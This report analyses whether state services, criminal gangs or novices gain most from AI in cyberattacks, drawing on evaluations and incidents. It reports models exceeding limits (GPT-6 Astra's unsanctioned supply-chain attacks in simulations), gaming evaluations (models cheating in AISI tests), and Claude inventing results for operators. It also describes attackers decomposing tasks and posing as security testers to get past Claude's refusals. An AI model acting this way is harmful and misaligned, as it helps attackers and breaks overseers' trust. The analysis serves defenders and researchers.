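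This helps to explain why skilled attackers may gain more than novices. It does not show that state services gain more than criminal gangs, since good gangs also have people who can spot a false result. Experiments on less skilled people cannot settle that question either. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a RAND trial meant to fill a gap in knowledge about attackers below expert level, so it did not test the top tier. The simulated experts in Murray and colleagues' study did consider an OC5 service and expected AI tools to hinder it, but that result came partly from how the study averaged its estimates.

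### More operations with the same experts

Even a service with the best hackers has a limited number of them. Irregular's *Offense at Scale*, written by researchers who evaluate AI models' hacking abilities, calls this limit "attacker scarcity". According to the paper, a software company with 50 employees faces little risk of expert intrusion, even with poor defences, because the people who could carry it out have better targets.

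Suppose a service has 300 operators and each operation occupies 15 of them for a year, so it can run 20 operations a year. If AI halves the labour each operation needs, the service can run 40, even though its operators are no more skilled. Its volume uplift is 2 and its efficacy uplift is 1. The extra operations will probably do less damage than the first 20, because the service had already picked its most valuable targets.

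If AI takes over a share *p* of the labour in each operation, the same staff can run 1 ÷ (1 − *p*) times as many operations. That is twice as many if *p* is 50 percent and five times as many if it is 80 percent. But *p* is a share of all the work, including recruiting insiders, reading the stolen files and deciding what risks to take. If hacking is half the labour, a model that did all the hacking would only double the number of operations.

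The need for secrecy also limits what state hackers gain from AI. They reuse their tools, and each use of a tool gives defenders a chance to discover it. If every operation has a 2 percent chance of exposing a shared piece of malware, the malware will last 50 operations on average, which is five years at ten operations a year but only one year at 50. A service that carries out more operations will therefore run short of secret tools sooner, unless AI also helps replace them.

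### The British judgement on states and zero-days

In January 2024, Britain's NCSC judged highly capable states best placed to use AI in advanced cyber operations. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, it expected that in the near term only those states would have the money, training data and expertise to use AI's full potential in such operations. It expected most other groups to use or adapt commercial and freely downloadable models.

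The agency thought it highly likely that the most significant development would be AI help in finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. It also thought it highly likely that by 2027 AI would improve the zero-day methods of skilled attackers who can adapt a model or build their own for the purpose. This forecast weakens the claim that a service with zero-days has no use for more. Each zero-day works only against particular products and loses much of its value once the maker issues a fix.

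However, the attacker best placed to use AI does not necessarily have the largest uplift, because a state may get more out of a model than a gang does and still improve less on what it could already do. The NCSC also draws on classified intelligence and publishes its judgements without the evidence behind them, so outsiders cannot tell whether it had seen states finding zero-days with AI or had inferred from states' resources that they would.

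The forecast may already be out of date. In June 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned in the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of threats. According to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, the agencies expected the hacking abilities of the leading models to become broadly available within the year. If that happens, building a private model will give a state a shorter lead than the NCSC supposed in 2025. In its summary of the warning, *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya still expects the most advanced operations to remain limited to highly capable states, but its wording follows the NCSC's so closely that it adds little independent support for the forecast.

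### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the most detailed public account of a state group using AI throughout an operation. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, detected an attack on about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002.

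The group built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and connected it to ordinary security-testing software. The system split each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or checking a password, and handed them to separate instances of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The operators also pretended to work for security firms and told Claude it was helping to test defences.

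| Stage | Claude's work | The operators' work |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Entered the targets and persuaded Claude to take part |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped several targets' systems at once | Gave general direction |
| Initial access | Found flaws, then wrote and tested attack code | Reviewed the findings and approved the attack |
| Lateral movement | Collected passwords and worked out what each one opened | Approved the use of passwords and entry to sensitive systems |
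| Exfiltration | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Decided what to take |
| Records | Documented the whole attack | Apparently passed the access to other teams |

In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours on gaining access, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. If Claude did that share of all the work, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations.

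The true multiple is probably much smaller. Anthropic based its estimate on the pace, number and pattern of requests, and software that makes several requests a second will account for most of any such count. Anthropic could see only what passed through Claude, so it could not measure the work of building the system or the work of the teams that apparently took over afterwards. Claude also exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check everything it claimed.

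Lim accepts that the campaign was significant but doubts it was typical. Lim calls autonomous attacks "largely aspirational" and says people still direct most operations and check what the AI produces. CrowdStrike likewise finds that attackers have not adopted autonomous methods at scale. Anthropic's account is also hard to check because it names no victims, gives no evidence for the attribution to China, and lists none of the technical traces that other defenders could use to look for the same intruders. Above all, nobody knows how many of the 30 organisations the group would have breached without Claude, so the case can't be used to measure uplift.

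It is also unclear whether GTG-1002 belongs to the top tier. Anthropic describes it as well resourced and professionally coordinated, and its targets would suit a major intelligence service. But it relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools, with little malware of its own, and sent its work through an American company. By technique alone, this looks like an OC3 operation, or at most OC4. The group may still be more capable than that, because leading services use crude methods when those are enough. If GTG-1002 is part of a leading service, then that service used AI to save labour on routine work. If it is a contractor or a lesser state group, its gains belong to the middle tier. Either way, the campaign provides little evidence about OC5 operations.

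### Keeping the work away from the provider

GTG-1002 also shows how exposure can harm an attacker. Over ten days Anthropic banned the group's accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities, and two months later it published the group's methods. A more careful intelligence service would not have appeared in Anthropic's records, so the cases that AI companies find tend to involve attackers who accept the risk of exposure.

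Careful services can instead use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on private computers. Users can remove these models' safeguards, and no provider sees their requests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

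When an operation takes years to prepare, waiting four to seven months to keep it secret is a small sacrifice. But open models could fall further behind again. GLM-5.2 roughly matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, but AISI warns that this does not show whether open models will soon match the much stronger systems that appeared in April 2026.

States may also find other ways to catch up. In September 2026 the American signals intelligence agency NSA, with the FBI and the US cyber defence agency CISA, accused AI companies based in China of distilling American models on an industrial scale, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. If distillation works well enough, a Chinese intelligence service could get much of an American model's ability from a domestic company. The claim that secrecy keeps top intelligence services away from useful AI is therefore the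 weakest part of the ceiling argument, at least for states that can run capable models themselves.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the stock of zero-days

Lohn sets out five possible levels of AI progress, the third of which is "expert". A leading service would learn little from a model below that level, so the ceiling argument is strongest there. A model at expert level would amount to extra staff. With a model above that level, even the best hackers could do things they could not do before.

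Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to Lim's summary, the model found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser without human help. It identified thousands of serious flaws and succeeded in 72.4 percent of its attempts to develop working exploits. Anthropic gave access only to selected companies, through its Project Glasswing programme. The results come from Anthropic's own testing and do not show how many of the flaws would be useful in a spying operation, but they are good evidence that AI can help people who look for zero-days.

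The same ability can also hurt a service, because defenders may find and fix the flaws it has been keeping secret. A gang that relies on published flaws has no secret stock to lose. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a service discovers ten usable zero-days a year and loses a fifth of its stock each year to fixes. The stock settles at 10 ÷ 0.2, or 50. If defenders' use of AI raises the yearly loss to two-fifths, the stock shrinks to 25. If the service then uses AI to find 30 a year, the stock grows to 75. A top service could therefore gain or lose from the same model, depending on who uses it faster.

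### The 32-step simulated attack

Finding flaws is only part of an intrusion. To test the rest, AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 computers in which an attacker must complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete all 32.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the simulation, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also solved 73 percent of AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. It failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment. However, it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so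 the failure reveals little about its ability to attack machinery.

A newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). With so few attempts, the newer version could outscore an equally good earlier one by at least this much about one time in eight. The newer version also finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence of improvement. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

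Later results mostly concern open models. In July, GLM-5.2 got about as far through The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5. The same month, AISI reported on its blog that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which is a reason to be cautious about small differences between scores.

Money seems to help, since models got further when AISI let them process more text, and performance was still rising at the limit it set. But a full run with Claude Opus 4.6 cost only about $85, so even an OC1 attacker with $1,000 could pay for eleven. At that price, a state's budget gives it little advantage on a network of this size.

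The simulation differs from a top-tier operation in ways that matter to the ceiling argument. The attacker starts with access to the network, which is often the hardest thing for a service to get. The designers built weaknesses into the network, no defenders are watching it, and the model faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, and says it cannot tell how the model would do against well-defended ones. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reported that the model cannot reliably attack hardened networks, but AISI had not tested it on any. AISI has said that it is building simulations with active defences, but none of the post titles on its blog up to October 2026 mentions results from one.

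Alarms could change the results a great deal. If each of the 32 steps had a 5 percent chance of alerting a defender, an attacker would complete them all unnoticed about one time in five. At 1 percent, it would be nearly three times in four. Much of a leading service's skill lies in keeping that chance low, a skill AISI's test does not measure. Failure also does more harm to a spy service than to a gang. A gang that fails in 7 of 10 attempts can move on to other victims, but a service may have only one ministry it wants to spy on, and a failed attempt alerts that ministry.

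A spy service also cannot be sure that an autonomous model will stay within its orders. In September 2026 AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. In a supply-chain attack, the intruder compromises a supplier to reach its customers. A criminal might welcome the extra victims, but a spy service could lose years of hidden access if its model attacked a company without orders.

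## Whether organised criminals and mid-level state groups gain most

A leading spy service can use the labour AI saves to run more operations, but the extra operations will be against less valuable targets. A ransomware gang's victims differ less in value, and the two-hundredth firm it extorts may pay as much as the hundredth. If a shortage of labour limits the gang, it can turn the labour AI saves into harm more easily than the spy service can.

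### Skilled enough to check, too few to scale

In the CSIS commentary, Lim gives the usual argument that the middle tier gains most. These groups know enough to check what a model produces and use it, but they have lacked the resources to work fast and on a large scale. Novices gain less because they lack the knowledge, and leading states gain less because they already have most of the resources.

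Suppose an intrusion needs 20 scripts, or short programs, and a model gets one in ten wrong. A novice who notices none of the errors gets a fully working set about one time in eight, while a gang member who fixes nine errors in ten gets one about four times in five. Such errors have reached real attacks. CrowdStrike found that two strains of ransomware, FunkLocker and RALord, shared encryption flaws that came from templates generated by WormGPT, a model tuned for cybercrime. A programmer who understood encryption would probably have noticed them.

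However, this advantage over novices shrinks as models improve. If the model gets only one script in a thousand wrong, a novice who checks nothing still gets a working set 98 percent of the time. CrowdStrike expects attackers to need less human checking as the technology advances, so the middle tier's lead over the low tier may be temporary.

AI can also help a gang that is short of staff by saving time. Suppose an attack takes 100 hours of work, including 40 spent writing scripts. If a model writes the scripts and the gang needs only 10 hours to check them, each attack takes 70 hours, and the same people can attack about 43 percent more firms. Hiring would have a similar effect, but a recruit would want a share of the money and could be an undercover police officer.

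The case that organised criminals and mid-level state groups gain more than leading states is weaker, because leading states are also short of experts and AI can save them the same hours. A criminal gang gains more only if its extra attacks are worth more, which depends on whether it can turn extra intrusions into money.

### What CrowdStrike and Google concluded

The claim that the middle tier gains most comes in large part from one sentence in CrowdStrike's report on 2025. The company considers it highly likely that "moderately resourced threat actors, such as PUNK SPIDER" benefit most from AI. Punk Spider is its name for the gang behind the Akira ransomware. Lim cites this sentence and adds a second example, North Korea, which the sentence does not mention.

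CrowdStrike does not explain how it measured the benefit or give figures for how much each tier of attacker gained from AI. Elsewhere in the report, it lists Punk Spider among the sophisticated ransomware groups, so "moderately resourced" seems to describe the gang's means rather than its skill, which fits Lim's argument well.

Punk Spider, the most active ransomware group CrowdStrike saw in 2025, carried out 198 intrusions that year, 134 percent more than in 2024. The gang used a script written by Google's Gemini to collect passwords from backup software, and probably used scripts written by the Chinese model DeepSeek to shut down databases and destroy evidence. CrowdStrike says such scripts don't fundamentally change how an attacker works but can make essential parts of an attack much easier. It does not estimate how many of the extra intrusions AI made possible, and a ransomware gang can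 also grow by recruiting affiliates.

CrowdStrike also charts the growth in incidents for four groups that use AI. Punk Spider's incidents grew most, followed by those of Famous Chollima, a North Korean group, which rose 109 percent. Incidents involving Fancy Bear, the Russian state group that sent the LAMEHUG malware to Ukraine, grew less than either. Lim's argument predicts this order, but the evidence is weak because incident counts are a better measure for gangs, which want more victims, than for spy services, which may be content with the same few ministries. CrowdStrike's best-known figure, an 89 percent rise in attacks by AI-enabled groups, doesn't help rank the tiers because it combines groups of every kind.

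AI can help a group use a wider range of techniques, as well as work faster. CrowdStrike thinks Frantic Tiger, a group it links to India, probably used AI to build malware with uncommon file formats that the group knew little about. A small state group can't employ a specialist in everything, so it may gain more from this help than a larger one that can.

Google's threat intelligence group published its assessment, *From Prompting to Autonomy*, on 8 September 2026. Townsend (2026), in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, reports that criminals and state-backed groups are increasingly using AI to automate and enlarge their attacks. The word "reach" is apt because attacking as many targets as a state does is easier than staying hidden in one of them for years.

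"Lesser-resourced" also covers more than the middle tier. In 2025 Google had already concluded that the underground trade in AI tools was making hacking easier for unsophisticated attackers with little money. Its assessments therefore suggest that attackers below the top tier are gaining, but do not show that gangs are gaining more than novices.

In one of the report's cases, Google suspects the attacker was seeking money. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems and then assembled a team of AI agents from a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions. The agents scanned for targets, fixed problems as they arose and stole thousands of credentials. CyberInsider reports that building the system and launching the operation took less than six hours in total. The attacker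 would still have to use or sell the credentials to make money from them.

Attackers also steal access to AI. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* describes an intruder who used a leaked access token to set up AI services and powerful computers at the victim's expense. It adds that prices for such stolen credentials more than doubled in 2026. This suggests strong demand, although tighter controls by AI companies could also have raised prices. Gangs that can get AI this way don't have to pay for it, so a state's larger budget gives it less of an advantage.

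AI may also help criminals do work that few of them could do before. In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first zero-day exploit that the company believed an attacker had developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google thinks it may have prevented this by finding the exploit first. *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* (Larsen, 2026) identifies the attacker as a cybercriminal. Leading states already had zero-days, so gaining another changes less for them than it does for a criminal group.

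Later evidence shows all three tiers gaining. In November 2026, the technology chief of Google's Mandiant said that a small team could now attack hundreds of organisations, according to Hindustan Times' *Google, CrowdStrike and Kroll struggle to handle surge in AI-powered cyberattacks*. This is what Lim's argument predicts for small, skilled groups. But in the same article, CrowdStrike described a group that allegedly works for Chinese intelligence and had targeted hundreds of organisations since mid-October with an AI tool's help. CrowdStrike also said that less skilled hackers could now carry out attacks once associated with advanced state groups.

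### The breach of nine Mexican government bodies

The fullest account of a small, capable attacker using AI comes from Mexico. Between December 2025 and February 2026, someone broke into nine government bodies. According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), the victims included the federal tax authority, the national electoral institute and Monterrey's water utility. The company Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the attacker's materials, and its researchers do not believe the attacker has ties to a foreign government.

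Lim describes a single capable operator, while Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*, which also relies on Gambit, describes a small group. The article reports that the stolen data included 195 million identities and tax records and 15.5 million vehicle records. Mexico has only about 130 million people, so the first figure probably includes duplicates, companies or people who have died.

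Anthropic's Claude at first warned the operator about the malicious purpose of the requests. It took the operator 40 minutes to get from a refusal to a live attack. After that, Claude planned the intrusion and wrote and ran the tools, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 sorted the information that came back from the servers. TechRadar's *Mythos enters the chat* gives the main numbers from Gambit's report:

- Claude Code generated and ran about 75 percent of the commands.
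- The attack used about 400 custom scripts.
- GPT-4.1 produced about 2,500 reports on the servers' data, which went back to Claude for use in further attacks.

Claude's safeguards slowed the attack repeatedly but never stopped it. The operator still directed every stage.

Gambit asked Dragos, which specialises in industrial system security, to examine the intrusion at the water utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes more than 350 files, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. One was a 17,000-line, 49-part program that Claude kept improving as parts of it failed. The software for controlling compromised computers went from basic to professional in two days. Dragos found nothing new in the techniques, many of which anyone can read about online, but concluded that AI had cut days or weeks of tool-building to hours.

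We can roughly estimate the labour needed without AI by guessing how long each task would take by hand. If each script took half a day and each report took an hour, the 400 scripts would take 200 days of programming and the 2,500 reports a little over 300 working days of reading and writing. That is more than two years of work for one person. The campaign lasted about two and a half months, so finishing in time would have taken a team of about ten. On RAND's scale, AI would have raised a one-person OC2 operation to the output of an OC3 team.

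The estimate is probably too high, because nobody without AI would have written 2,500 reports. A person would have read less, used existing tools where possible and perhaps attacked fewer organisations. They might have breached several of them anyway, since Dragos lists weak authentication and default passwords among the weaknesses that AI exploits quickly. But some of the difference is surely real, because most gangs can find ten competent people only by sharing the proceeds with them.

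The 75 percent figure has the same weakness as Anthropic's estimate that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of GTG-1002's tactical work, because quick commands make up most of the count and human decisions add little to it. The two figures count different things, but they give no reason to think AI did a larger share of the work for the lone operator than for the state group.

The Mexican case also doesn't clearly belong to one tier, because the operator had the skill of the middle tier but the staff of the low tier. The case is good evidence that AI can make up for missing staff, but rather poor evidence that established gangs gain more than other attackers, because those gangs already have staff.

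At the water utility, AI seems to have given the attacker enough knowledge to identify a valuable target within hours, but not to break into it. The attacker had no apparent knowledge of industrial control systems, but Claude recognised a server as a likely route to them, studied the manufacturer's documents and tried a long list of passwords. None of the passwords worked, and Dragos saw no sign that the attacker got any further. We can't tell from one failed attempt whether a specialist would have succeeded.

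In another case, Amazon's researchers reported in February 2026 that a small group had used widely available AI tools to help it break into more than 600 firewall devices across dozens of countries.

### North Korea's IT workers

Some mid-level state groups benefit most from AI when they use it to pass as someone else. One such group, which CrowdStrike calls Famous Chollima and others call Jasper Sleet, includes the North Koreans who take remote IT jobs at Western companies under false names.

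Lim describes the workers using AI at every stage. They use image tools to make fake identities, and they use deepfakes to hide their faces in video interviews. OpenAI has confirmed that the workers used its models to prepare for interviews and complete coding assignments. Once hired, they use coding assistants to do the job and messaging tools to manage several accounts, so one worker can hold three or four jobs at once.

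This involves very little hacking, but it achieves much of what a hacker wants. An employee has a login, a work computer and a plausible reason to look at the company's files, so he does not need to find a flaw in its software.

Lim's argument about skill fits these workers closely. They can program, so they can tell when a coding assistant has made a mistake, but many would struggle to convince a foreign employer that they were, say, Americans living in Texas. AI gives them fake faces and fluent English. It also lets one worker do more jobs, although neither CrowdStrike nor Lim estimates how many jobs a worker could hold without it. Famous Chollima's activity roughly doubled in 2025, but more workers or a larger effort to find them jobs could also explain the increase.

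The operations' earnings are harder to assess. Lim credits them with about $2.02 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, but that figure probably covers North Korean cryptocurrency theft in general. CrowdStrike attributes a single theft of $1.46 billion in February 2025 to a different North Korean group, Pressure Chollima, which tampered with software the victim received from a supplier. Wages from remote jobs probably make up little of the total.

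The usual tests of AI also miss how useful it can be in these schemes. Hacking benchmarks like Cybench don't cover job interviews, so a model could score zero on them and still be very useful to these workers. Safeguards would have trouble preventing this use, because a request for help with a coding assignment looks the same whether it comes from a North Korean worker or an honest applicant. An AI company that refused all such requests would lose a large part of its business.

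### Do criminals change when technology does?

In RUSI's *Beyond the Hype* (August 2026), Will Lyne and Jamie MacColl argue that predictions about AI and crime start from a false premise. They write that money drives change among cybercriminals, who tend to innovate when they lose a source of income rather than when a new technology appears.

Their main evidence is the history of ransomware. When it became a large business in the late 2010s, much of what the software relied on had been in banking malware for nearly a decade. Criminals had changed how they made money. Gangs stopped extorting individuals and turned to organisations, which could pay more. They ran attacks by hand and fitted their demands to each victim. They divided the work among specialists, and some organised themselves like companies. Cryptocurrency gave them a cheap and reliable way to cash out, and they built brand names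 so that victims would trust them to keep a bargain.

Lyne and MacColl add that so many organisations are poorly defended that criminals have a practically unlimited supply of victims. A gang whose phishing emails work has little reason to spend time and take risks on something new. They therefore expect criminals to experiment with autonomous AI agents, but not to adopt them widely unless existing methods become much less profitable. They note that even JADEPUFFER, which researchers had described as ransomware run by an AI agent, needed a person to choose targets, build the infrastructure and oversee the attack.

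A serious objection to the claim that the middle tier gains most is that a model that finds more victims will not make a gang richer if it already has as many as it can handle. The NCSC and NCA's white paper gives this objection some support, since it attributes most ransomware incidents to poor upkeep, which criminals hardly need advanced AI to exploit.

But the objection is stronger against predictions of a revolution than against a claim about uplift. Having a model write scripts takes little innovation, and a gang can keep the same methods, victims and prices while doing the work in fewer hours. Akira seems to be an example. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, says the gang has many victims because it sticks to an established playbook, and CrowdStrike found it using AI-written scripts. Lyne and MacColl could be right about why criminals invent new kinds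 of crime even if AI is making the old kinds less work.

Their theory predicts slow adoption of AI only while the gangs' current business does well, so adoption could speed up quickly if profits fell. That might happen if companies patched faster or paid ransoms less often, perhaps because AI helped them restore their systems. Gangs would then have the motive that Lyne and MacColl think they lack today, and AI agents would be ready for them to use.

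### The Gentlemen's rise

The ransomware group The Gentlemen is a useful test case because it has grown quickly and has changed both its business terms and its tools. Krebs on Security (2026) reported in June that the group had become the second most active ransomware group by number of victims. It attracted skilled hackers by promising affiliates 90 percent of every ransom.

That is a business innovation of the kind Lyne and MacColl describe. LevelBlue, a security company, thinks the group also benefits from earlier ransomware experience, existing relationships with affiliates and access to resources. A newcomer could not have got these from an AI model.

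In May 2026 someone advertised internal chats and data from The Gentlemen on criminal forums. KELA's *Inside The Gentlemen Leak* (2026) found that the group had borrowed methods from Black Basta, an older ransomware gang, and had used AI for "vibe-coding", or describing a program to a model and letting it write the code. Unit 42 attributes the group's success to its generous payouts and custom tools, so AI may have contributed by helping to build the tools.

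The two explanations may be connected. An operator that keeps 10 percent of each ransom earns half as much per victim as one that keeps 20 percent. It can afford this if it attracts twice as many successful attacks or if its costs fall. Cheaper programming would lower its costs, though none of these accounts estimates by how much.

Some of its affiliates may also use AI in the intrusions themselves. According to Falcon Internet's *When the AI Ran the Hack* (2026), a secondhand account of another Gambit report, an attacker used Claude Code throughout a campaign that began by late June 2026 and compromised at least eight organisations. Gambit linked the attacker to The Gentlemen with only medium confidence. If the link is right, at least one affiliate adopted an AI agent while ordinary ransomware was still doing well, earlier than Lyne and MacColl's theory would suggest. But one affiliate's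 use of AI does not show the widespread adoption they doubt.

### Which steps limit a ransomware gang

How much a gang gains from AI depends on which step of its work limits it. Suppose it can break into 60 firms a month, take over the networks of 20 and negotiate with 10. A model that doubles the number of break-ins or network takeovers adds no ransoms, because the gang can still negotiate with only 10 victims. A model that lets it negotiate with 20 doubles its income. Beyond that, the number of networks it can take over becomes the limit.

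AI has improved most visibly at breaking into victims' systems, which may be the step that matters least for many gangs. Lyne and MacColl do not expect the flaws found by models like Claude Mythos Preview to change the number of ransomware victims much, because gangs already have plenty of firms to attack. When Cl0p used the MOVEit flaw to take data from more than a thousand victims, it showed signs of struggling to manage them all. But access to large, well-defended companies is still scarce, so a gang that could use AI to break into richer victims might earn more from the same number of negotiations.

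Working inside a victim's network takes skilled people time, and AI clearly helps. The Akira scripts belong to this stage, as does most of what Claude did in Mexico. CrowdStrike found that criminals took an average of 29 minutes to move from their first foothold to another computer in 2025, down from 48 minutes in 2024. It believes AI helped attackers speed up, but the average includes attackers who used none. AI can also read stolen files, and a gang that knows a victim's finances and most embarrassing documents can choose a better ransom to demand.

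Negotiating a ransom takes time because each victim wants proof, haggles and delays. IT Brew's *Ransomware actors pitch automated chatbots* (2025) reports that the ransomware service Global Group was advertising a chatbot that would talk to victims and pressure them psychologically. One specialist said a few attackers were already using such systems, which can negotiate at any hour and in another language. Grayson North, a consultant at GuidePoint Security, had not yet seen one in use.

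North's team sometimes appeals to a criminal's sympathy by explaining that the victim is a tiny family firm without a million dollars. A gang could gain from using a chatbot because such appeals may not work on it. But a badly made chatbot could lose the gang money. North joked about telling one to forget its instructions and hand over the decryption key for a penny, though he does not recommend trying.

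AI seems to help less with laundering. Lyne and MacColl write that cryptocurrency has made it easy to cash out, which suggests that cashing out limits gangs less than it once did. AI-made identities like those of the North Korean workers might help criminals open accounts to move money through, but someone still has to accept the cryptocurrency and hand over cash.

Earning trust may be the step AI helps with least. A victim pays because it expects the gang to unlock its files and keep its secrets, and an affiliate joins because he expects his share. Both judge the gang by what it has done before. The specialists in Murray and colleagues' study made the same point about unknown gangs. Careless use of AI could even damage a gang's reputation by leaving errors in the encryption, because victims who pay and still can't recover their files will warn others.

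AI probably helps an established gang more than a new one, because the established gang already has affiliates, launderers and a name that victims recognise. Its gain may still be modest relative to what it could already do if it has few negotiators. If AI speeds up intrusions but not negotiations, the number of victims will grow faster than the ransoms. Victims who don't pay are still harmed, because recovering from an attack is expensive either way.

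### The gang that was too busy to collect

A story that circulated in December 2026 seemed to show this. According to the headline of TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'*, hackers were launching so many AI-based attacks that they had no time to collect the ransoms. The article retold a Reuters report, which The Business Times published in full as *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026).

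The claim rests on one account of one victim, given to Reuters by Guy Segal, chief executive of Sygnia, an Israeli company that investigates intrusions. He described an American firm that had agreed to pay a ransomware gang. The gang replied that it was too busy, asked the firm to wait and promised to return when it had capacity. The firm appears to be one that Sygnia had turned away on 29 October for lack of staff, so Segal may not have seen the negotiation himself. Reuters does not name the gang or say whether it used AI.

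The rest of the Reuters report is stronger evidence that breaches increased in the autumn. Most of the 16 companies Reuters surveyed said breaches had risen sharply in October. But Sophos and Huntress saw no increase from the year before, and Rapid7 found that minor intrusions had risen while severe ones had not. If Rapid7's finding holds generally, many of the extra intrusions are not turning into the most damaging attacks.

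Segal's story is plausible because Cl0p seems to have had a similar problem in 2023. AI agents couldn't yet run much of an intrusion then, so a backlog alone doesn't show that AI caused it. The story does suggest that at least one gang was losing money because it had too few negotiators to deal with all the victims willing to pay. Lyne and MacColl expect this kind of pressure to make criminals innovate, and Global Group had been advertising a negotiation chatbot since 2025.

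## Whether novices gain more than either

One argument is that the least skilled attackers gain most from AI. A novice usually has no victims because he never gets through the break-in, so AI that gets him past that step changes what he can do far more than it changes the work of an established gang, which may already have more victims than it can handle. Che, Poveda and colleagues start from this view in *Script Kiddie Uplift*, where they describe script kiddies as attackers who "stand to gain the most from AI-assisted coding". They wrote eight attack tasks simple enough for a novice and tested whether mid-2025 models would help when someone split a harmful job into innocent-looking steps. Tasks like these can show whether a model would help a script kiddie, but not whether it would help him more than a gang.

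### Skill without training

The strongest support for the claim is Schneier's distinction between skill and ability. In his essay on Schneier on Security, he recalls that seven members of the hacker group L0pht told a US Senate committee in 1998 that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. He thinks this was partly bravado, but hackers did need skill to do damage in those days. Ready-made attack tools then increased the number of potential attackers, and Schneier expects AI to increase it dramatically. Skilled hackers already had most of the ability, so they have less to gain.

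Schneier also worries about who the new attackers will be. Any doctor could poison someone, but few do, and he attributes this to long training that instils a moral code along with the knowledge. People who get the ability from AI skip that training. This argument is weaker for hacking, because many skilled hackers taught themselves, and ransomware gangs are full of skilled people who aren't restrained by any professional code.

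The number of novice attackers matters more when they use AI models than when they all run the same script, because a model does not act the same way every time. If a model breaks into a given network in 3 of 10 attempts, and the attempts are independent, at least one of ten novices who each try once will succeed about 97 percent of the time. More attackers can also try more servers. An anonymous reader replied under the essay that the number of script kiddies hardly matters, since a defence that stops one of them will stop them all, which is roughly true when everyone runs the same script against the same server.

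Schneier's history is a problem for the claim that novices gain most from AI. If ready-made tools had already given script kiddies much of an expert's ability, AI can add less.

### RAND's randomised trial

Aguirre and colleagues tried to measure the gain directly, in a trial that AISI commissioned from RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted a series of hacking challenges. Some were novices, and others had technical backgrounds, including some in cybersecurity. The researchers gave a random half access to AI and put the rest in control groups without it. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may already be keener or more skilled than those who don't.

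The challenges formed three attack chains, each running from start to finish. They covered work on networks, taking control of operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. The AI tools included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants used them as chatbots, so they could ask for advice or code but had to carry out the attack themselves. They had eight hours for the harder challenges.

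On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Most of the estimates were not statistically significant, so differences of this size could easily have arisen by chance.

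A trial of this size can settle little. Suppose half the participants were novices, so that each of the four groups (novice or technical, with or without AI) had about 39 people. Suppose also that about 8 novices (20 percent) finished the easiest chain without AI and about 15 (38 percent) finished it with AI. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true effects that fit the result reasonably well, would run from a loss of 2 percentage points to a gain of 38.

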